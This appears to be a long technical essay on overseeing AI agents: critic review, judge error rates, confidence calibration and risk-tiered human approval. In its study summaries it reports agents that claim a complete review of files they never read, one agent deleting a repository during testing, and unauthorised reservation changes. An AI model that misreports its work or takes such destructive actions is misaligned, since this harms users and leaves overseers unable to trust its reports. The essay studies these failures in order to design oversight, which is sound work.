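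A critic could give the agent a specific fault to repair. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in lines that contain an IP address, tested it and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the agent corrected the pattern. In another task, the agent translated a COBOL program into Python. The critic tested a transaction that produced a negative balance and found that the added minus sign broke the record format.

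These gains are increases in the share of runs that pass hidden tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed such tests. Zhang and colleagues also chose many tasks that the models sometimes failed, which left more room for improvement than easy routine work would. With about 90 runs per model and design on each benchmark, changes of a few points in one model's score could be due to chance. Much of the visual average comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which gained 82.8 points with a critic that saw only the changes, while the other six models gained between 7.6 and 12.9.

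Showing the critic the whole trace had mixed results. On Terminal-Bench it raised the gains from 5.9 to 8.4 points and from 6.9 to 9.5. On SWE-bench it helped one type of critic and hurt the other. On the visual tasks, critics that saw only the changes produced larger gains, 21.2 points compared with 13.2, or 23.8 compared with 21.6 when they had to look at the rendered result. The trace also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend showing it the task and the changes by default.

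This advice makes sense for coding, where the task and the files contain most of what a critic needs. In the coat example, the change is an $80 payment, which the critic cannot judge without the policy and the earlier messages. It could read these in the shop's own records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

More review brought further gains on Terminal-Bench. With one critic and one round, agents solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics reviewing the same version raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds with one critic raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent received all their objections together and revised its work once.

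Some checks broke working output. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that published files from two branches of a code repository. Qwen3.7-Max, which was told to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the files, and the rebuilt version failed, although the same model passed without the instructions. On the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to recheck its work, which led it to publish test content and leave it there. Kimi's score also fell from 60.7% to 58.3% after a second round of review, a difference of only about two runs. Saving a copy before each check would let the harness restore the earlier version.

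Interrupting a run can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) concerns critics that step in when they predict a run will fail. An interruption may rescue a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded, and whether interrupting helps overall depends mostly on how the agent responds. Even a critic that predicted failures perfectly would have raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. Where disruption is common, waiting and choosing among finished attempts was more effective.

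### How many errors critics miss

The harness study measured whether critics improved the final work, but it did not report how often their verdicts were wrong. Two other studies, one by Rosset and colleagues and one by Im, compared critics' verdicts with human labels. Rosset and colleagues used two sets of runs by a web-browsing agent, one of 140 labeled by in-house experts and one of 106 labeled by outside annotators. Im gives errors as shares of all conversations, so the miss and false-alarm rates in the table are those shares divided by the estimated shares of bad and good conversations (43% and 57%).

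| Check | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser tasks (in-house / outside labels)** | | |
| WebVoyager's critic with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's critic with GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| **Customer service** | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% |
| Rule on expected database changes | 50% | 3% |
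| Benchmark's full answer key | 16% | 20% |

For each item on its checklist, the Universal Verifier, a critic built by Rosset and colleagues, picks out the most relevant screenshots from the whole run so that it does not overlook a brief error in the middle. It scores the work with and without the screenshots to find claims that the images contradict. A separate pass looks for things nobody asked for, such as an added warranty. With these checks, it misses very few bad runs but still rejects almost a third of the good ones. Giving a stronger model to the critic from WebVoyager, an older benchmark, also reduced misses and increased false alarms.

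Human labels are an imperfect standard too. The Universal Verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures the annotators had missed. Anchoring could explain some of them, because the annotators knew the verifier's verdict when they reconsidered.

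In Im's study, giving a critic the company's policy was of limited help. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and rejected 11 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but rejected 40 of the 55 correct conversations. GPT-4.1-mini approved all 11 forbidden changes with or without the policy. Even the two people often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy, so the rules themselves may be part of the difficulty.

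*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports better figures for a critic of computer-use runs. Human reviewers judged 475 of 480 runs the critic had accepted to be fully successful, compared with 25 of 480 it had rejected. These figures are shares of accepted and rejected runs, not miss and false-alarm rates.

### Missing evidence and shared errors

A polite, fluent conversation can hide a serious mistake. In one of Im's examples, the agent cancelled a flight reservation against policy, but the conversation ended smoothly and the critic passed it. The small critic passed 92% of the conversations that failed against the answer key. Asking it again would hardly have helped, because its two verdicts on the same conversation matched 98% of the time.

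A critic that lacks the relevant facts can also reject good work. Im tested a verifier that examined each database change before the agent made it. To keep the input short, the verifier received only recent messages and the first 800 characters of each. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, past the cutoff. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the system then blocked the change. In another conversation, the shortened record left out the customer's identity check. Forbidden changes occurred in 11% of conversations without the live checks, and the checks did not significantly reduce them.

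Adding a second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two critics each catch 80% of bad outputs. Out of 100 bad outputs, the first misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second catches 16 of those 20, and together they catch 96%. If both miss the same outputs, the second adds nothing. Between these two cases, the share of bad outputs that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

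In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this kind of overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that value, the two checks in the example would catch about 90% of bad outputs. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

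Those were short text questions, and the overlap may differ for agents' work. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, gives similar values, with a correlation of 0.53 between critics from the same model family and 0.34 between critics from different families. There, however, the panel did better than any single critic. Using different families therefore removes some shared errors, but many remain. Models may also favour their own work, as they did in Epoch AI's trial. Khullar and colleagues cite research that links this preference to the familiarity of a model's own text.

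Checks that use different evidence should be less likely to miss the same errors. For the refund, a critic that reads the conversation and a program that reads the payment record can both fail, but usually for different reasons. Extra checks also add false alarms. If two independent checks each stop 10% of good outputs, and either can stop an output on its own, together they stop 19%.

### When every output can get the same check

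Rules and state checks usually use so few resources that they can run on every output. The main burden is maintenance, since someone has to correct a rule that rejects good work or update an expected state that is out of date.

A critic can also be cheap enough. Independent review added at most 25% to the average cost of a run in the harness study, and Im paid $5.10 to have a small model, given the policy, review all 2,160 conversations. But if every objection goes to a person, reviewer load matters more than the price of the model. If the Universal Verifier checked 100 runs, 20 of them bad, at the error rates measured against the outside labels, it would stop about 18 bad runs and 25 good ones.

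Zhang and colleagues avoided this load by sending objections back to the agent. A critic can then reasonably review every draft or code change, as long as the agent can still revise the work and the harness keeps the earlier version. A payment or deletion may be impossible to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest critic in Im's study, either let through about half of the forbidden changes or rejected most of the good conversations, so its approval alone would be a poor reason to allow an irreversible action.

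## How far an agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent can estimate how likely its work is to be correct, and people can use those estimates to check only the work it is unsure about. A shop might pay every refund that the agent rates as at least 90% likely to be correct and have an employee check the rest. If the ratings are good, the employee checks a small share of the refunds, which includes most of the mistakes.

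Review by risk works only if the agent tends to give its bad runs lower confidence ratings than its good ones. Otherwise the employee could just as well pick refunds to check at random. The ratings must also be roughly accurate, so that about nine in ten refunds rated 90% are correct. If only five in ten are correct, the shop is accepting many more wrong refunds than it expects.

An agent's confidence rating is also unreliable if the agent has not seen the facts that should lower it. An agent that never opened the employee's message about the coat's deadline has no reason to doubt its decision to refuse the refund. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in its tests left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or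 did not mention the gap.

### Measuring confidence

A useful score needs both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to rank good runs above bad ones. Suppose an agent completes ten runs. It gives five of them a 90% chance of being correct, and three of those are correct. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and two of those are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers calculate it by grouping runs with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ECE is 0.25. Researchers usually divide the confidence scale into ten equal intervals.

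The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A run rated at 90% has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average over the ten runs is 0.305. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so an agent cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating.

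AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen good run has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The five good and five bad runs form 25 pairs. The good run has the higher score in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the bad run has the higher score in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. A random score gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

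| | Original ratings (90% and 60%) | Corrected ratings (60% and 40%) | 50% for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.305 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Correcting the ratings removes the calibration error but leaves the runs in the same order. If half the runs succeed, rating every run at 50% also gives no calibration error, but it doesn't help decide which runs to review. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state their confidence and warns that much of the improvement in expected calibration error came from the agents learning their average success rates.

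### Estimates before, during and after a run

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines across about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, produced a patch for each task. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the patch would succeed. This agent could read files but not change them or run the tests.

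The estimating agent saw the task and the existing code before the run, the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the finished patch after the run. In another version of the check after the run, it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
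| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch did not improve the ranking. AUROC was slightly lower after the run than before for all three models, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch acts as an anchor. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimate was 45%, because the agent could not look up the browser engine's exact name for the setting. The estimate rose to 82% once there was a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

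Confidence estimates fell during the run, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. They fell in both successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two groups stayed within about 5 points of each other, so a falling estimate was not a reliable warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates became better at separating successful runs from failed ones as the run went on (AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

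Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates and sometimes exposed a real fault. In a book catalogue, a one-line patch was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary check put confidence in the patch at 85%. The agent that looked for bugs put it at 25%, having correctly found that a later function would still drop the identifier. Looking for bugs took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary check.

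Of the estimates for failed patches, 72% were at least 0.7 after the ordinary check, compared with 45% after the search for bugs. A team that reviewed only patches rated below 0.7 would therefore miss those shares of the failed patches.

Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both overestimated in every case. Agreement between the models was also poor evidence that they were right. Before the run, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

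### Correcting the level without improving the ranking

Because the models consistently overestimated their success, someone with records of past runs can correct their estimates. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate. It cut the ECE of GPT's post-run estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with the 0.30 achieved by looking for bugs. But the curve keeps the runs in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

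Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so it did little more than correct their overall level. It lowered Claude's estimates by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so it may also have helped these two models rank good patches above bad ones. Neither difference is statistically significant.

If the scores of good and failed runs follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.58 means that their averages are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.58) ≈ 0.29 standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 65% of runs fail, as GPT's did, the median score of all runs is about 0.10 standard deviations above the average score of failed runs. A reviewer who checks the lower-scoring half of all runs would therefore see Φ(0.10) ≈ 54% of the failed ones.

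Reviewing the less confident half therefore catches about 54% of failures, compared with 50% for a random half. In 100 runs with 65 failures, the reviewer would see about 35 failures instead of 32 or 33, and leave the other 30 unchecked. With perfect ranking, all 50 reviewed runs would be failures. The 95% confidence interval for this AUROC is 0.46 to 0.70, which corresponds to catching 48% to 60% of failures.

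### Newer models and other kinds of work

Later studies still find overconfidence, but some find that confidence ranks successes above failures much more reliably. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and give a confidence score at every step. The final scores had an average AUROC of 0.85. In the model above, an AUROC that high would place 68% of failures in the less confident half. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the final confidence scores of the three models tested had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87.

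The level was still wrong. On the research questions, average confidence at the end was 65% although only about 31% of runs succeeded, and the ECE was 0.34. The choice of threshold therefore makes a large difference:

| Runs sent for review | Share of failures caught | Share of reviewed runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Final confidence below 80% | 46% | 95% |
| Final confidence below 90% | 76% | 88% |

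In these tests, low confidence was a good reason to check a run. But the averages imply that roughly half of the runs rated at 80% confidence or more were wrong, so a high rating was a poor reason to skip the check.

None of the measures that Li and colleagues tried had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run on the research questions. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so an early score described an approach that they later abandoned. In one of the three sets of questions, agents switched in 87% of runs. They switched less often on Terminal-Bench, where earlier commands change the files that later commands use, and the halfway AUROC there reached 0.66 to 0.78.

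It is hard to say how much of the improvement since the study by Kaddour and colleagues comes from newer models. The tasks were different, and the newer agents rated work they had done themselves and could see everything their tools returned, while the agents making estimates in the earlier study could only read a patch. Agents still overestimate their success when they make the estimate before starting work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on two sets of terminal tasks by 13 and 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 and 41.

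An agent's confidence may be least reliable on the most open-ended work. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested whether an agent could predict how much a conclusion would change if someone repeated the analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 for data with a real effect and 0.18 for data without one. Most of its answers fell between 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, a cautious-looking range that gave readers little help in identifying fragile conclusions.

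### Using the whole trace

The trace offers more evidence than a single number at the end. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which works as follows:

1. The harness records the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote.
2. A program reduces these probabilities to 48 features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run began and ended, and how long it was.
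3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each feature from past runs labelled as successes or failures. A penalty on large weights reduces the risk of learning patterns that are due to chance, and one version drops most features altogether.
4. For a new run, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

The table compares this reduced version with two simpler scores: the agent's stated confidence, and the average token probability in the last step, rescaled to fit past results.

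| | Stated confidence (ECE / AUROC) | Last step, rescaled (ECE / AUROC) | HTC (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

Simple rescaling accounts for most of the fall in calibration error on the first two tests. AUROC rose on those tests by about 0.10 over stated confidence, which is the more useful gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration is excellent but the ranking barely improved. The Brier score fell from 0.196 to 0.140 on the first test, from 0.523 to 0.213 on the second, and from 0.531 to 0.090 on Humanity's Last Exam.

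HTC needs relatively few labelled runs. Trained on 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks trained on the same data. But it needs access to token probabilities, which not every model provider offers. These probabilities are also weak evidence without the other features. *CURA* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, reports that in one set of runs they gave no information about failure beyond what the length of the run gave.

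Reviewers can ask an agent for a confidence score at every step and combine the scores, which requires no token probabilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared the last score, the average and the minimum, which was included because a run may be only as reliable as its weakest step. For an ordinary agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the last score had an AUROC of 0.913, the average 0.783 and the minimum 0.667. The minimum had a lower ECE than the last score (0.255 against 0.306) and a lower Brier score (0.236 against 0.258), so it was the best of the three for estimating the overall success rate but the worst for choosing which runs to review. The three AUROCs ranked in the same order in a simulated online shop.

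Multiplying an agent's confidence scores for each step gives a score for the whole run, since every step has to go right, but this product gets smaller as the run gets longer, whatever scores the agent gives. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) checks for this by replacing the agent's scores with random numbers. If the product then predicts failure about as well as before, it is measuring the length of the run.

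Choosing a threshold for these combined scores requires labelled runs, but computing them does not. The agent can also act on a low score itself. In the full method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, when a step scores below the threshold, the agent reconsiders it using its own explanation of what it was unsure about. Success on ALFWorld rose from 63.6% to 74.3%. But reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, so a high score after several rounds of it may be a sign that the run is going wrong.

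### Signals inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They can contain information about a run that does not appear in its text. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two ways to use activations from small open-weight coding models.

One method measures how far the activations move between reasoning, acting and receiving feedback, and summarises the movement in 28 features. The other takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run and compresses the average to 64 numbers. Both methods then use a logistic regression trained on labelled runs to turn the numbers into a probability.

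For the largest of the three models, the second method reached an AUROC of 0.81 on command-line tasks, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python programming. HTC scored 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66, and the average token probability scored 0.63, 0.62 and 0.56. Across all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score, but not always the best ECE. In one case, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, so their average closely matched the success rate but they barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

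There were 200 labelled command-line tasks and about 1,000 of each other type, with four-fifths used for training each time. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so most companies that use a commercial model over the internet cannot use this method.

Activations may be particularly useful when the records are wrong. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect. In the hardest cases, the record listed the step as successful whether or not it had worked. A simple classifier trained on the activations had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, 0.16 to 0.24 higher than that of the model's own score. On phone tasks, ten labelled runs were enough for the classifier to beat that score. A shop with ordinary access to the payment system would still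 do better to look up the payment.

The agent itself can also be trained to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the final outcome, using about 1,000 labelled steps from each of three simulated environments. On recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, from 0.58 to 0.72 and from 0.46 to 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained model's confidence still carried some information that the formula lacked, but much of its score could reflect how far the run had progressed.

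### Hard tasks and bad runs

A confidence score can also perform well just by reflecting how hard each task is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. Rating every run of the easier task at 90% and every run of the harder one at 10% gives an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, because all ten runs have the same score.

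In the larger data sets, fewer than one pair in a thousand consisted of two runs of the same task by the same model. A score based only on how often each task failed reached an AUROC of 0.945. Monitors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task. Stopping bad runs early became worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven newer models on SWE-bench Verified. Simple programs that read the trace of a run in progress predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.62. The share of 16 other models that failed the same task predicted it with an AUROC of 0.92. Adding the trace to information about the task and the model did not measurably improve the predictions, though a stronger model reading the same trace might predict failure better than the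 simple programs did.

This is a serious problem for deciding whether to stop or repeat a run, but less so for deciding what a person should review. If an agent fails most cases of one type, someone should look at those cases, whatever the score measures. But a team may be able to find them without a confidence score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that predicted success with an AUROC of 0.841 using only the properties of the task. A shop could similarly have an employee review every return with an extended deadline. Where most requests look alike, the type of task is little help in predicting failure, and the score has to separate good runs from bad ones.

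### Testing confidence before using it

An agent's confidence is worth using to route work for review if it helps reviewers find errors that simpler information would miss. It is best suited to finished runs where the agent has seen the relevant records and the team has enough labelled results to check its scores. Even then, a score for likely correctness does not measure the harm an error could do, which has to be considered separately.

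A team can test a score on its own work as follows:

1. Choose finished runs at random, including ones with high confidence. A team that labels only the runs it already sends to people will not find the confident mistakes.
2. Save each score as the system would produce it in live use, before anyone knows the result.
3. Have someone judge each run against its acceptance criteria without seeing the score. For the refund, this means searching the shop's messages, since the agent's summary may omit the one that matters.
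4. Calculate the AUROC for all runs and for each type of task. Compare it with the run's length and with the past failure rate for that type of task.
5. Count the errors that each method would catch with the number of reviews that people can actually do.

Suppose a shop labels 500 of its agent's refunds as right or wrong and finds 50 errors, but its staff can normally review only 100 refunds in a batch of that size. Reviewing 100 at random would catch about 10 errors. If reviewing the 100 with the lowest confidence scores catches 18, the score seems useful. But if reviewing refunds for orders with a staff message about the deadline catches 25 within the same limit, the shop should start with that rule and check whether the confidence score finds any of the other 25 errors.

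An AUROC measured on a small sample can be inaccurate. With 200 good and 200 bad runs, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.05. With the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, it was about 0.12. If most of the agent's work is good, a team has to label many more than 400 runs to find 200 bad ones.

To use the scores as probabilities, for example to accept work with at most a 5% chance of error, the team also has to rescale them. It should fit the rescaling curve on some of the labelled runs and check it on the rest, especially near the threshold, because a curve that is accurate on average can still be far off for the highest scores.

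The team should repeat the test when the model, the harness or the type of work changes. HTC trained on one set of factual questions worked about as well on a second set as a version trained on that second set. But a version trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for a version trained on the exam itself. Their AUROCs were nearly the same (0.645 and 0.644), so a check of the ranking alone would have missed the poor calibration.

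## Sorting work into tiers by possible harm

Work that an agent is more sure about can still be more worth checking if a mistake would do more harm. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a $20 refund and 99% sure of a $5,000 one. If both estimates are accurate, the expected loss is $2 for the smaller refund and $50 for the larger. An employee with time to check only one should check the larger. Tiers based on possible harm settle such choices in advance for each kind of work.

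### Building the tiers

A team can build its tiers in four steps:

1. List every action the agent can take with its tools and every output that someone will rely on. If one tool covers actions with very different consequences, list them separately.
2. Score each item on reversibility (whether someone can undo it, and at what cost), reach (how many records or systems it changes at once), the people affected and how badly, and novelty (how often the agent has handled this kind of case before).
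3. Assign a check to each tier, and each item to a tier.
4. Decide which events during a run move the work to a stricter tier.

For a shop's service agent, the result might look like this, with three tiers in which the agent acts alone, acts and notifies an employee, or waits for approval:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | People affected | Novelty | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing changes | One order | Nobody | Daily task | Act |
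| Exchange a coat for another size | Yes, until dispatch | One order | One customer | Daily task | Notify |
| Refund $80 within the normal deadline | Only if the customer pays it back | One payment | One customer and the shop | Daily task | Notify, after automated checks |
| Refund $80 where a staff message may have moved the deadline | Only if the customer pays it back | One payment | One customer and the shop | A few a month | Approve |
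| Refund all 300 buyers of a faulty coat | Hardly | 300 payments | 300 customers and the shop | First time | Approve |

Combining the scores takes some judgement. Nobody can unsend a message, for example, but one with the wrong delivery date does little harm. It helps to imagine the worst plausible error and estimate what damage would remain after staff had done all they could to repair it. Written examples keep different people's scores consistent. When Anthropic graded the harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10, it gave 0 to a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to permanent harm across a company, such as leaking all its source code.

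The three tiers in the table come from *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. The autonomous tier is for low-risk, reversible actions, the notify tier is for medium-risk actions, and the approve tier is for actions that are high-risk or irreversible. Read literally, the last rule would require approval for every email to a customer, because a sent email can't be undone. A team should therefore decide how much irreversible harm it can tolerate.

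AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent cannot skip them. An automated filter first removes requests that break policy and leaves the ambiguous ones for people. Each approval request has a time limit. If nobody answers, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a refund, that would be to leave the money unpaid and tell the customer that a decision is pending. AWS offers this as good practice and gives no measurements. The notify tier in particular depends on someone reading the notices in time to act on them.

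Outputs need tiers too, because a false conclusion in a report can do harm even if the agent changes no records. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels of review for research by AI agents: automated checks for all results, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims. Agents could explore freely, but their findings would get closer review once someone intends to assert them. The paper also proposes stopping work for a human check when confidence falls, when outputs look abnormal, or after a set number of experiments or hours of computing.

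For the shop, a run should move to a stricter tier when the agent selects a tool from that tier, when an action would change more records than expected, when two records conflict, or when the agent cannot find a fact the decision depends on. Software can detect the first two from the tool call. The run has to move before the action executes, so the gateway must hold the action while it checks.

Sometimes the law sets the tier. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems for hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, which leaves most of the tiering to the organisation. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless it has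 been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

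### A scoring rule in AgentRunner

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, calculate a risk score for each task. Their system, Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner, runs on a commercial platform for chains of shops and similar businesses, where agents coordinate schedules, write training programmes and analyse operations. The score combines four signals, each between 0 and 1:

*R* = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × crossing + 0.15 × past failures

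The operation signal is 0 for reading, 0.3 for changing one record, 0.7 for changing a batch and 1 for the most severe operations. The objects signal is the number of business records affected, rescaled to a maximum of 1. The crossing signal is 1 if the task spans more than one brand or location and 0 otherwise. The past failures signal is the share of similar tasks that failed in the previous 30 days. Pan and Hou used 120 tasks labelled by experts to set the weights and the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60.

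The score helps determine which of three tiers applies. In the Light tier, a worker agent's plan goes straight to the gateway that runs the tools. The Standard tier adds a critic, which reviews the plan before execution. The Full tier adds a verifier, which checks the result afterwards, and a recovery agent, which proposes repairs.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to change the opening hours of many shops belonging to two brands. This is a batch write that crosses a boundary. If the objects signal is 0.4 and 20% of similar tasks have failed, the score is:

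0.35 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.245 + 0.100 + 0.250 + 0.030 = 0.625

That is above 0.60, so one would expect the Full tier, which Pan and Hou describe as being for batch changes, work that crosses boundaries and other high-impact tasks. But the rule printed in their paper gives a different answer:

- Light, if the score is at most 0.25, the task writes nothing and its scope is at most one unit
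- Standard, if the score is at most 0.60 or the task writes something
- Full, otherwise

Because of the "or" in the second line, every task that writes anything goes to Standard, whatever its score. Only reading tasks can reach Full, and they rarely would, since their highest possible score is 0.65. Pan and Hou report that 14.9% of tasks went to Full, so the software probably follows a different rule from the printed one.

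Removing the condition about writing from the second line would send the opening-hours task to Full, but other results would still be odd. A batch write to the largest possible number of records within one brand, with no past failures, scores 0.495 and would go to Standard. If the objects signal in the opening-hours example were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the score would be exactly 0.60 and that task would go to Standard too. The score also leaves out the amount of money and reflects reversibility only through the type of operation. An $80 refund and an $8,000 refund, each a change to one record, would score the same. A shop using such a formula would need separate rules for large payments and other cases where a low score should never reduce the review.

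The tier can rise during a run if a worker in the Light tier selects a tool that writes, the critic finds an undisclosed risk, the task spreads to more records or across a boundary, or the gateway rates a call as medium or high risk. The worker cannot lower the tier again. The orchestrator, the agent that chose the tier, can lower it only once the risk has been resolved, though an administrator can also step in. About 8% of tasks moved up. The one-way rule slows some work, since about 3% of Standard tasks were harmless queries that had moved up, for example because they mentioned several brands. These typically took 4.2 seconds longer.

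### What AgentRunner's results measure

Pan and Hou compared the tiered system with several alternatives on 537 tasks collected from the platform over four weeks:

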